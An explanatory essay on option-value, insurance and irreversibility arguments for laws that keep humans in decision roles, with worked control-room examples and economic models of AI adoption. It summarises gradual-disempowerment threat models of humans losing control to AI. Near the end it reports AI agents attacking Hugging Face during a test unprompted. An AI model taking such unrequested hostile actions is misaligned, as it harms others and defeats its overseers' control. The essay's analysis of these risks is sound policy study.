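# Option value and insurance arguments for paying the costs of keeping humans in control

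## Requirements to keep humans in a role, and what they cost

A human-role mandate is a law or rule that requires a person to fill a role or make a decision that a machine could handle. Some of these rules predate artificial intelligence (AI) and some respond to it. Each has a foregone benefit, which is whatever machines would have added without the rule, such as output, speed, accuracy and sometimes lives saved. Defenders think this loss can be worth accepting to keep humans in control. Critics answer that the usual defences would justify a loss of any size.

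California's Senate Bill 1120, enacted in September 2024, governs how health insurers review requests for treatment. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. An older requirement applies to the electricity grid, where the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for operators. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires them to staff every real-time control position with people who hold a valid certificate. An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified person at the same position.

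The European Union's AI Act is a borderline case of a requirement to keep humans in a role. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override a high-risk system, not that one be present. Article 26 obliges deployers to assign that oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, which creates a role someone has to fill. (Lawmakers have postponed the first batch of high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.) But the person who fills the role may not exercise judgement in it. The same work cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with AI help. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily, accounted for 45.5 per cent of their AI-assisted errors.

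### Estimating the foregone benefit

The usual estimate of a mandate's cost is the gain from delegating one task, times the number of tasks the mandate restricts, times the years it stays in force. No mandate supplies these numbers, so it helps to see how economists estimate the corresponding cost for a whole economy.

*AI Economics* (2026) estimates the gain from AI by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks AI can do, the fraction of those where using it is cost-effective, labour's share of income (about 0.65), and the average fraction of working time saved per task. The post compares estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI company Anthropic. Both use nearly identical figures for the range of tasks and labour's share, so the whole gap between their answers comes from the time saved per task. Acemoglu took his figure from controlled experiments, while Anthropic had its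 own model, Claude, estimate how long people would have needed for the tasks it handled.

That last number is uncertain. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that Claude cut task time by an average of 80 per cent across 100,000 conversations. *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that savings on that scale across the American economy could raise labour productivity by as much as 1.8 per cent a year for a decade. The Decoder reported that this estimate fell by half when Anthropic later accounted for how often Claude failed at the work. Among requests made through Claude's programming interface, about 60 per cent of tasks under an hour succeeded, compared with about 45 per cent of tasks over five hours.

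Neither Acemoglu nor Anthropic was estimating the cost of a mandate. An analyst who uses their method to do so has to count only the tasks the mandate restricts, rather than all the tasks in the economy, and has to allow for failures. Because models improve, the gain per task may be much larger in year ten than in year one, in which case multiplying the first year's gain by the number of years will understate the cost of a long-lived mandate.

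Governments use the value of a statistical life to put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. In the United States it is about $10 million per death avoided. FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds* describes a forecast from Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, that rapid deployment could prevent 490 deaths, 8,800 injuries and 23,000 crashes a year by 2035, a safety benefit of $9.4 billion a year. At $10 million each, the avoided deaths would make up about half of that benefit. Aurora has a commercial interest in a high estimate. The forecast also estimates the benefit of the technology, not the cost of a law requiring a human in the cab. If such a law still let the software drive, the truck's owner would lose the saving on wages but might keep much of the safety benefit.

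### An invented control room

Suppose an electricity control room makes 40,000 routine decisions a year about balancing supply and switching lines, and using software instead would save $250 per decision. But the law requires the company to employ dispatchers who can run the grid unaided, and to give them enough real work to keep that ability. The company forgoes $10 million a year in savings, or $200 million over twenty years without discounting.

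The $10 million is a premium, a regular cost paid to keep a protection in force. It pays for a human fallback, meaning people who can do the task without AI when the AI fails or the company withdraws it. NERC's real standard is similar to this invented law but less demanding. It requires certified competence, including in emergency operations, while the invented law requires dispatchers who can work with the software switched off.

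Some people in the industry expect such arrangements to be temporary. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) "wholeheartedly" supports keeping humans in the loop for energy, but expects companies to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the systems grows. Much of the dispute is about whether that release could be reversed.

### Gradual disempowerment

A locally sensible choice matters little in a single control room, but it is more worrying when thousands of organisations each make it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this worry at length.

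They begin with why institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but they think it matters more that economies, states and cultures have always needed human labour and thought to function, and so have had reason to keep humans fed, educated and reasonably willing. Because this dependence has always existed, its effect is easy to miss.

Competition then gradually reduces the human role. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that hands decisions to AI, since AI works without rest and the firm can copy it for the price of computing. Rival states put the same pressure on each other in military matters and economic planning. Meanwhile, workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes machines more likely to replace them. In this account, humans can lose their role even if no one wants that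 and no AI system seeks power.

It would be natural to hope that one part of society could correct another, with governments, say, protecting people whom the economy no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the links between the parts are as likely to spread the damage:

- Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
- A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens. The comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and are less responsive to the people they govern.
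- AI systems that write the news, the entertainment and much of the conversation change what people want and believe, and that can make it harder for them to organise.

Remedies can also backfire. If the state pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people can eat, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

This would be permanent because people would also lose the means of correcting it. A strike has little force against an employer who does not need the strikers, and an automated security force could predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect. Brutal governments of the past still needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and tended to collapse when they failed to meet their people's basic needs. An automated state would lack even that limit. The decline might also be hard to see, because total output could be growing fast the whole time.

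The claim of permanence is an argument from incentives, supported by historical parallels. No society has gone through the process. Kulveit and colleagues titled the work a position paper when they published it in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Other writers contest this step. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in the scenario only reinforces the decline, as if people would not resist it. He points to the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811–1812 and to screenwriters bargaining over AI in 2023, and he expects countries with different institutions to end up in different places. His objection seems fair against the claim that the outcome would be global and uniform. It is weaker against the claim that the outcome would be permanent, since Jedlička himself says the direct impact of machine-breaking was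 often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why later revolts might fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. This objection is narrower but harder to answer, since anyone who claims permanence has to show separately how people would lose each of these.

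Someone can accept the whole argument without supporting requirements to keep humans in a role. Kulveit and colleagues list required human oversight among the possible responses, but say it will probably serve mostly as a stopgap. Such rules sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A country that adopts them alone may also fall behind countries that do not. Even where the rules keep people in their jobs, those people could lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. The loss could happen if those teams win while producing work out of line with what people working unaided would value.

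### The three replies, and the objection to them

Defenders of mandates have three replies to the objection that mandates are costly. The first is that removing people from a role may be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it or that undoing it would cost far more than preventing it would have. A company that dismisses its dispatchers can advertise for new ones, but by then the people who could have trained them may have retired, and young people may have trained for other work.

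The second reply treats retained control as something worth buying, either as an option or as an insurance policy. These are different purchases.

Option value is the value today of keeping a choice open for later. Suppose the control room keeps its dispatchers for five more years, until the software has been tested in severe storms. If the software works well, the company can dismiss the dispatchers then, having spent $50 million on waiting. The company still has them if the software works badly. If it had dismissed them at the start, getting them back would be impossible, or at least very expensive. The part of option value that comes from expecting to learn something before choosing is called quasi-option value, and it is zero if the company would learn nothing by waiting.

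The insurance argument does not depend on learning more about the risk later. A household that already knows its risk of fire still buys insurance, and does not regret it in a year without a fire. The insurance value of keeping dispatchers in the control room depends on how likely the software is to fail, how much worse a blackout would be if no one could take over, and whether the dispatchers could actually run the grid when needed. If they could not, keeping them would have no insurance value, however little it cost.

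Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare the $10 million a year with people's willingness to pay, the most they would give up to obtain or keep the protection. Often no one has measured that. Break-even analysis instead calculates how large the unmeasured benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost. Economists used this reasoning in a dispute over damming Hells Canyon, when they calculated how much preserving the canyon would have to be worth to outweigh the benefits of the dam. If having dispatchers would save $1 billion in a serious failure, the rule breaks even if they do so once every hundred years. The calculation does not show that failures are that common, but it gives people a specific figure to debate.

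The third reply is that the potential loss cannot be priced. Its defenders hold that a society risks losing collective agency, the power of a people to decide together how it is governed and to change that decision. They consider collective agency and money incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both, so they think it is a mistake to ask how many dollars' worth of it a mandate protects.

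Critics object that each of the three replies would justify any cost. Nearly every change permanently destroys something, and there is always more to learn by waiting. A sufficiently terrible disaster makes any premium look small, and a value beyond price outweighs any sum. The critics say the defenders could make the same arguments if the control room cost $10 billion a year instead of $10 million.

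The way to test that rejoinder, here and in the cases that follow, is to ask when each argument would no longer justify paying. The option argument for keeping the dispatchers might no longer hold once the software had a long enough record in bad weather. The insurance argument might fail if keeping them cost more than the losses they could be expected to prevent, or if they couldn't keep the lights on in a drill.

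## The Hells Canyon dams: where the irreversibility argument was worked out

Economists worked out the irreversibility argument in the early 1970s, during a dispute over whether to dam Hells Canyon. The canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. It is an excellent site for hydroelectric power because it is narrow and steep and the river is large, but a dam would flood it permanently.

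Idaho Power, a private utility, built three dams upstream and completed the last in 1967. Between 1957 and 1962, other utilities and the federal government proposed competing plans for another dam, the most profitable of which was at a site called High Mountain Sheep. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, chose one of the plans. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the commission had hardly considered whether anyone should dam that stretch of the river at all.

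John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified at the new hearings. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) set out the analysis behind his testimony. Economists had usually treated the loss of wild scenery as outside economics. Fisher and colleagues counted it as a cost of the dam but could not measure all of it, so they did a break-even analysis, solving for the wild canyon's value in its first year.

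### The break-even calculation

A dam's annual benefit is the amount it saves compared with the cheapest alternative source of electricity, here a thermal power station. This saving shrinks over the dam's life because the dam keeps the technology it opens with, while utilities replace old thermal plants with better ones. *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) reports that the cost of thermal power had fallen by about 4.5 per cent a year over the previous two decades. Allowing for further progress lowered the gross value of the dam's power by only 5 to 10 per cent, but it removed about half of the dam's net value, because the dam was only slightly cheaper than the alternative. That left a present value (what all the dam's future benefits are worth today) of $13.8 million, at a discount rate of 9 per cent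 a year.

The canyon's value was likely to rise. Nobody can build a second Hells Canyon, and a growing and richer population wanted to visit wild places. The central assumptions were that demand for visits would grow by 10 per cent a year until the canyon reached capacity in year 20, and more slowly after that. The price people would pay for a given number of visits would grow by 5 per cent a year. On these assumptions, each dollar of benefit in the first year implied a present value of $172.35. Dividing the dam's value by that figure gives the break-even point:

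$13,809,000 ÷ 172.35 ≈ $80,122

Fisher and colleagues compared this break-even figure with an estimate of $895,000 for the first year, which was eleven times as large. State fish and game agencies had counted the visitors, and the economists assigned a value to each day, such as $5 for a day by the river and $25 for a day hunting big game. They had no proper study of demand, but they thought these values conservative given what private landowners charged. When they varied the growth and discount rates, the break-even figure ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000, so even the highest was a sixth of the estimate.

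A conventional study would instead have recommended building the dam, because it would have compared the $895,000 with the dam's average annual benefit, which was $2.9 million before any allowance for technical progress.

The result therefore depends on the assumption of growth. If the canyon's annual value had stayed flat, the break-even figure would have been about $1.24 million, and the estimate would have fallen short. Steady growth of about 2.5 per cent a year would have been enough to break even. The economists assumed much faster growth, so their conclusion looks fairly safe, but it rests on a forecast about tastes and incomes.

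The dam was never built. Congress made the canyon a national recreation area in 1975, ending a long political fight, but that outcome is not evidence that the figures were right.

The result does not carry straight over to human-role mandates, which Fisher and colleagues did not discuss. In their study, the benefit of building the dam shrank every year because the alternatives kept improving. With AI, the option being given up is the one that improves. If the software gets better each year, the benefit forgone by keeping dispatchers grows, and a defender of the mandate would have to show that the value of keeping them grows too.

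### From the canyon to quasi-option value

Irreversibility matters in the canyon study even though its model includes no uncertainty. Fisher and colleagues showed that it can be right to hold back from a project that today's costs and benefits favour, if people would soon want to undo it but could not. They also noted that a decision to preserve the canyon could be revised later, for example if energy costs rose, but they did not estimate the value of that flexibility. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the losses they had not evaluated, explaining that they did not need to include it because the benefits to visitors were enough on their own to justify preservation.

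Option value was an older idea. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, had argued that a national park or a hospital can be worth something to people who have never used it, because they may want to one day. A private owner cannot easily charge them for this, and so might close a service that society would do better to subsidise. Reopening it could be very expensive.

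Weisbrod's option has value even if nobody learns anything in the meantime, whereas the theorem that followed the canyon study is about learning. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a developer who does not yet know what a wild area is worth but expects to find out. They showed that someone who expects to learn should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than someone who does not, even if neither is averse to risk. They called the extra value of holding back "quasi-option value". Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

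Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value exactly, using two periods. If the decision-maker waits in the first period, quasi-option value is the value of the future if they make the second decision after new information arrives, minus its value if they must make that decision without the information.

### The control room over two years

The invented control room illustrates this. All figures are in millions of dollars, without discounting. Delegating to the software saves 10 a year. The software has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, in which case using it in year two costs 60 instead of saving 10. The company will know which kind of software it has before year two, perhaps because other companies have used it through a bad winter. Once the company dismisses its dispatchers, it cannot get them back.

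If the company delegates now, it saves 10 in the first year. In the second it has a 0.8 chance of saving 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 60:

10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = 10 + 8 − 12 = 6

If the company keeps its dispatchers, it saves nothing in the first year. It then delegates only if the software is safe:

0 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

So it should wait, even though delegating now has a positive expected value and an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it.

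If delegating saves *s* in the first year, delegating now is worth *s* + 8 − 12. Waiting is worth 8, so delegating now is better only if *s* exceeds 12. The threshold would be lower for a company that expected to learn nothing by waiting. Delegating in year two would lose it 4 on average (8 − 12), so it would keep its dispatchers, which is worth 0, and delegating now would be better once *s* exceeded 4. The difference between the two thresholds, 12 − 4 = 8, is the quasi-option value.

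The same number comes from Traeger's definition. With *v* as the value of delegating in year two, it is the average of the best choices minus the best choice on average:

E[max(0, *v*)] − max(0, E[*v*]) = 8 − max(0, −4) = 8

Some writers define "option value" differently. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who study business investment, count only the improvement over the best now-or-never decision, which here is 8 − 6 = 2. Both figures lead to the same decision, but anyone who quotes an option value for a mandate should say which one they mean.

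Traeger also shows that quasi-option value is never negative for a decision-maker who uses new information well. Showing that a mandate preserves some quasi-option value therefore does little to justify it. If delegating saved 20 in the first year, the quasi-option value would still be 8, but delegating now would be worth 16, so the company should delegate.

This answers part of the critics' charge that the option argument would justify any cost. In the example, the argument justifies giving up at most 12 to wait a year, the expected loss that waiting avoids (0.2 × 60). Savings in later years don't change that limit, because a company that waits still gets them if the software is safe. If keeping the dispatchers cost $10 billion a year, then by this argument the company should dismiss them. But the limit depends on the size of the loss, so someone who assumes a large enough loss can still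 defend any premium.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Three conditions have to hold for the company to gain by waiting. Undoing the decision must be impossible or expensive, waiting must bring useful information, and someone must be able to act on it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists irreversibility and learning, along with uncertainty, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The ability to act is easier to overlook, since in Traeger's model the decision-maker always makes the better choice. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

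| Case | Delegating now | Keeping people for now | First-year saving at which delegation wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| The company learns nothing | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| The company can rebuild lost skill for 15 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| The company fails to act in half the bad cases | 6 | 2 | 6 |

If the company can rebuild the dispatchers' skill for 15 before the harm occurs, a bad outcome costs 15 instead of 60. The expected loss from delegating falls from 12 to 3, which makes delegating clearly the better choice. With the assumed saving of 10 a year, waiting would be better only if rebuilding cost more than 50. A defender of the mandate therefore needs evidence about the cost of recovery, such as how well pilots and doctors regain skills they have stopped using, and not just the claim that recovery would be difficult.

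The company also might not get a clear answer before year two. If the chance of getting one were three in four, waiting would be worth 6, the same as delegating now. At any lower chance, the company should delegate. Slow learning also favors delegating. If the answer took two years to arrive and the harm could not occur before then, waiting would cost 20 in lost savings to avoid the same expected loss of 12.

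It also matters where the information comes from. The example assumes that the company can learn while keeping all its dispatchers. If the only way to find out is to use the software, and the law forbids anyone to use it, then the law removes the reason for waiting. Economists have since built models of AI adoption around this difficulty. A trial may be the best answer. Suppose the company delegates a tenth of the work, with savings and losses in proportion, and this is enough to reveal whether the software is safe:

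(0.1 × 10) + 8 − (0.1 × 12) = 7.8

That is better than delegating everything now, which is worth 6, or keeping everyone and learning nothing, which is worth 0. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) likewise found that some standard conclusions need modifying when a developer can choose how much to develop, instead of all or nothing. A mandate that rules out trials needs a separate defence, for instance that even a small trial could do serious harm.

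### Whether anyone would act on the news

People may keep formal control of a system and still fail to use it. Managers who have promised investors the savings might delegate despite the warnings, or dispatchers might stay in their seats but approve whatever the software proposes. If this happens in half the bad cases, and the loss of 60 occurs anyway, keeping people is worth 8 − (0.5 × 12) = 2. Delegating now, which is worth 6, is then the better choice, because the company would often suffer the harm either way and would at least get the first year's saving.

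At a saving of 10 a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the failure rate in bad cases is below one in six. If the failure rate is above two in three, waiting has negative value. A company that knew its failure rate was this high would do better to rule out delegation permanently than to leave the choice to its future managers.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem about a much larger choice. Some people argue that we should prevent human extinction even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good, because survivors could later decide to let humanity end, whereas nobody could bring it back. The post replies that people in the worst futures would probably lack the power or the motivation to make that decision, because if they had both, their world would be unlikely to have gone so badly wrong.

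The post quotes several writers who reach similar conclusions, though not all of them dismiss option value entirely. Lukas Gloor argues that most expected suffering comes from futures that pass a point of no return by accident, which a later decision could not prevent. But he still thinks option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". A commenter complained that the post's title would lead people to think the objection applied to option value in general, when the argument was about extinction.

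That complaint is a reason to be careful about applying the objection to human roles, but part of the objection still seems to apply. People may be most likely to fail to act when the software is harmful, because the same commercial pressure could make a company adopt bad software and ignore warnings about it. On a larger scale, if governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they might be least willing to intervene when intervention was most needed. Even if people had made good decisions in ordinary years, we could then infer little about what they would do in a bad one.

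An important difference is that people in the extinction case have to do something drastic to use the option, and if they do nothing, humanity continues. Under a law that stays in force until someone repeals it, doing nothing keeps the dispatchers in the control room. Such a law protects against managers who would ignore a warning, though not against dispatchers who approve everything. But legislators may also fail to repeal it when the software turns out to be safe. If they failed in more than a quarter of those cases, waiting would be worth less than the 6 from delegating now.

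### Irreversible spending on the other side

Spending on protection can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this for pollution that builds up over time. A society that expects to learn more about the damage has a reason to emit less now, since it may be unable to undo the harm. It also has a reason to spend less on pollution-control equipment, because it cannot get the money back if the damage turns out to be small. These reasons conflict, and theory alone does not show which is stronger. Economists who later included both effects in models of climate policy disagreed about which was larger.

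Keeping people ready to take over can also require spending that nobody can recover, though Kolstad was not writing about human roles. If the company has to build a training simulator for its dispatchers at a cost of 3, and the simulator has no other use, keeping people is worth 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 from delegating now. Any such cost above 2 would change the decision. A defender of keeping people who counts the permanent loss of skill from delegating also has to count this spending.

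In a second article from 1996, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, Kolstad modelled greenhouse gas emissions and found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. A temporary mandate is attractive in a similar way, because the company could avoid some long-lived spending and the rule would end unless someone made a case for renewing it. But people would have to act to keep the protection, and they might fail to do so in the cases where the software was harmful. The choice between a temporary and a permanent rule depends partly on whether legislators are more likely to keep a rule they no longer need or to let a necessary one lapse.

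## Three models of AI adoption when harm cannot be undone

In the control-room example, the company found out whether its software was safe without using it. Economists who model the spread of AI disagree about whether society can do the same, and their answer largely determines whether they favour restraint. In one model, society learns about the dangers of AI as time passes. In another it learns by using AI, and in the most recent it learns both ways. None of these economists was writing about human-role mandates, so applying their results to such laws takes some care.

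### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy of many sectors. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then switch back, but for others the damage is permanent. The authors' examples include secondary schools, which may be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

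At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen. People learn this at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

Now imagine a planner who wants as much output as possible, after subtracting damage. The planner should switch a sector over once the gain in output today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the old technology currently produces *O* in a sector and the new one produces *N*, the rule is:

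*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [ *O* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) ]

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The part in square brackets is the present value of what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the two growth rates.

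Adoption should therefore be gradual. The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm and adds others as the probability of a disaster falls and the new technology's advantage grows. Switching every sector at once would leave many stuck with the new technology if a disaster happened. Adoption also tends to accelerate, because the expected loss is proportional to *μ*, and once *μ* is small, a further small fall makes switching worthwhile in many more sectors.

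More surprisingly, faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If a stuck sector does net damage that starts at $1 a year and grows along with the technology, the present value of that damage at a 4 per cent discount rate is $71 if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year (1 ÷ 0.014), and $500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent (1 ÷ 0.002). Faster growth increases the benefits too, but a planner who waits a year loses only that year's benefit, because the technology keeps improving in the meantime and the planner can adopt the better version later.

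In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of coming and would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Their formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology earlier, after about nine years rather than eighteen. But by year 30, only about 14 per cent of sectors should be using it, compared with 29 per cent for the slower one.

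The exact figures deserve little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they say all such values are hugely uncertain. The gap between 40 and 60 years also arises in large part because 3.8 per cent is so close to the discount rate. The direction of the result depends on the assumptions that damage grows with capability and exceeds the technology's benefits. In a sector where the technology would still be worth using after a disaster, faster growth can make faster adoption optimal.

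Unregulated firms would adopt AI too quickly, because each bears only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would solve both problems, but the government would need to know how much damage each sector could do. A cruder remedy is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the others free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, under their assumptions, some rule of this kind is better than no regulation.

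### Learning by doing

Mostly for simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on use, though they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a model in which use is the only way to learn. A planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share adopted, so a planner who adopts a third of it has a one-in-three chance of discovering the harm before the second decision. Gans calls it "lab learning" when people can instead discover harm without adopting the technology.

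The control room shows how much this matters. Suppose again that the software saves 10 a year if it is safe and costs 60 a year if it is harmful, in millions of dollars without discounting. This time the harm can occur in both years. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, the expected value of delegating everything in the first year is:

(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = −4

A company that expected to learn nothing would not use the software. But suppose it can undo the delegation. A year of full use reveals whether the software is harmful, so in the second year the company keeps it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Subtracting the first year's expected loss of 4 leaves a total of 4, so the company should delegate everything immediately and accept that loss to learn whether the software is safe.

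If the company cannot undo the delegation, it loses 4 a year on average, so it should not delegate any of the work. Delegating even part of it is not worthwhile at this level of risk, but can be at lower levels. The table gives the share of the work that the company should delegate in the first year. A company that expected to learn nothing would delegate if the chance of harm were below about 14 per cent, so the table uses one chance of harm below that threshold and one above it. The last column assumes that a lab has an even chance of detecting harm during the first year.

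| Chance of harm | Can the company undo it? | No learning | Learning by doing | Lab learning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | Yes | All | All | All |
| 15% | Yes | None | All | None |
| 12% | No | All | 61% | None |
| 15% | No | None | 47% | None |

When a company can undo its decision, learning by doing can only be a reason to delegate more. When it can't, learning leads the more optimistic company to hold back 39 per cent of the work in case the news is bad. The more pessimistic company would otherwise delegate nothing, but learning leads it to delegate almost half the work, because good news would let it delegate the rest. Lab learning is never a reason to delegate more in the first year.

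The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans notes that regulators already test drugs, medical treatments and building materials before allowing people to use them. This works when a product behaves the same way in testing as in the world, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have wider effects once everyone uses it. A test might also make AI look worse than it is. In schools, AI could make assessment harder and demotivate students at first, but later give them better ways to learn.

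For the control room, a simulator could show how the software handles past storms, but probably not how electricity traders would behave once they knew software was making the decisions, or how the dispatchers would behave after five years of watching it.

Gans cautions that his model has a single policymaker, whereas countries can learn from each other's experience and so may each experiment too little. He also leaves out the concern that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because it isn't clear that learning of either kind could guide policy on it. This is a large omission for anyone using the model to argue about collective agency.

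### A speed limit that responds to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm can scale up a technology but cannot scale it back down. The firm learns about the dangers both as the scale increases and as time passes. Scale and time can interact, since a side effect might appear only after many people have used the technology for long enough.

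The firm's interests differ from society's. It may capture a large share of the gains if the technology is good, or escape some of the harm if it is bad, so it is more willing to take risks. It may also know things that the regulator does not. The regulator can use taxes, caps or any mix of the two, and adjust them based on what it observes.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may choose any level up to the cap without tax or penalty. As the regulator learns more, it can raise the cap, but it never lowers it, since nobody can scale the technology back down. In the control room, a regulator might let companies delegate a tenth of their decisions in the first year, and then two-fifths if the first winter went well.

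No other policy can guarantee society a better worst-case outcome than the cap, whatever the firm knows or wants. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator could do no better than to run the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. If the firm knows more and the news is good, it goes up to the cap, and society gets what the regulator planned. It stops below the cap only if the news is bad enough, and a firm that is keener on risk than society will stop only when society would want it to stop too. On average, then, society does at least as well under the cap as under the regulator's own plan.

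This guarantee protects society only against a firm that has private information and a taste for risk. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, the cap will be too high and the guarantee will not prevent the harm. The proof also assumes that firms are at least as willing to take risks as society is, so it does not cover a company that avoids useful software because it fears lawsuits.

A firm may have reason to stay below the cap even if going up to it looks best on today's information. Holding back loses some of this year's gains if later news is good, but it keeps the firm from being stuck at a high level of adoption if the news is bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this the "option value of slowing down". It resembles quasi-option value, but some of the information comes only with scale, so holding back also means learning less. They illustrate it with diagrams and do not estimate its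 size.

They also ask whether a regulator would keep to the policy once it was in place. They show that, among policies with the full guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace. Any other policy with that guarantee must set the same cap and let firms reach it without a net penalty, so it can differ only in the charges and payments below the cap. Some of these would have to reward a firm for getting closer to the cap. The regulator would later want to cancel that reward so that a firm with bad news would stop sooner. The adaptive speed limit is a plain cap, with no such reward to cancel. However, the proof assumes a regulator that always wants what is best for society, so the result does not cover a government that comes under pressure from the industry.

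The model doesn't determine whether the cap should be high or low, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Acemoglu and Lensman on one side and Gans on the other, which depends on how much people learn from use compared with waiting. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development looked premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. A month later, agents built by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being asked to.

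### Amodei's request for a year or two

Also in July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Developers would have to use that time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

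He had become convinced of this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him what a more capable group of agents might do. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he has for the time: alignment, fixing weaknesses in companies' own operations, finding out what happens inside models, and improving tests.

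Amodei's request does not fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn at the same speed however little they use AI. Under that assumption, people would have learned about as much from a pause in 2023 as from a pause now. Amodei thinks a pause then "made little sense" because the models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His request also does not fit the version of Gans's model in which people learn only by using AI, because staying at today's level for longer would then have no special value.

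His argument depends on both kinds of learning, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo. Building today's models made it possible to study deception and cyberattacks by AI, and people can now learn more by spending time studying those models. His argument also depends on the next step up being hard to reverse, because otherwise companies could take it, see what happened and retreat.

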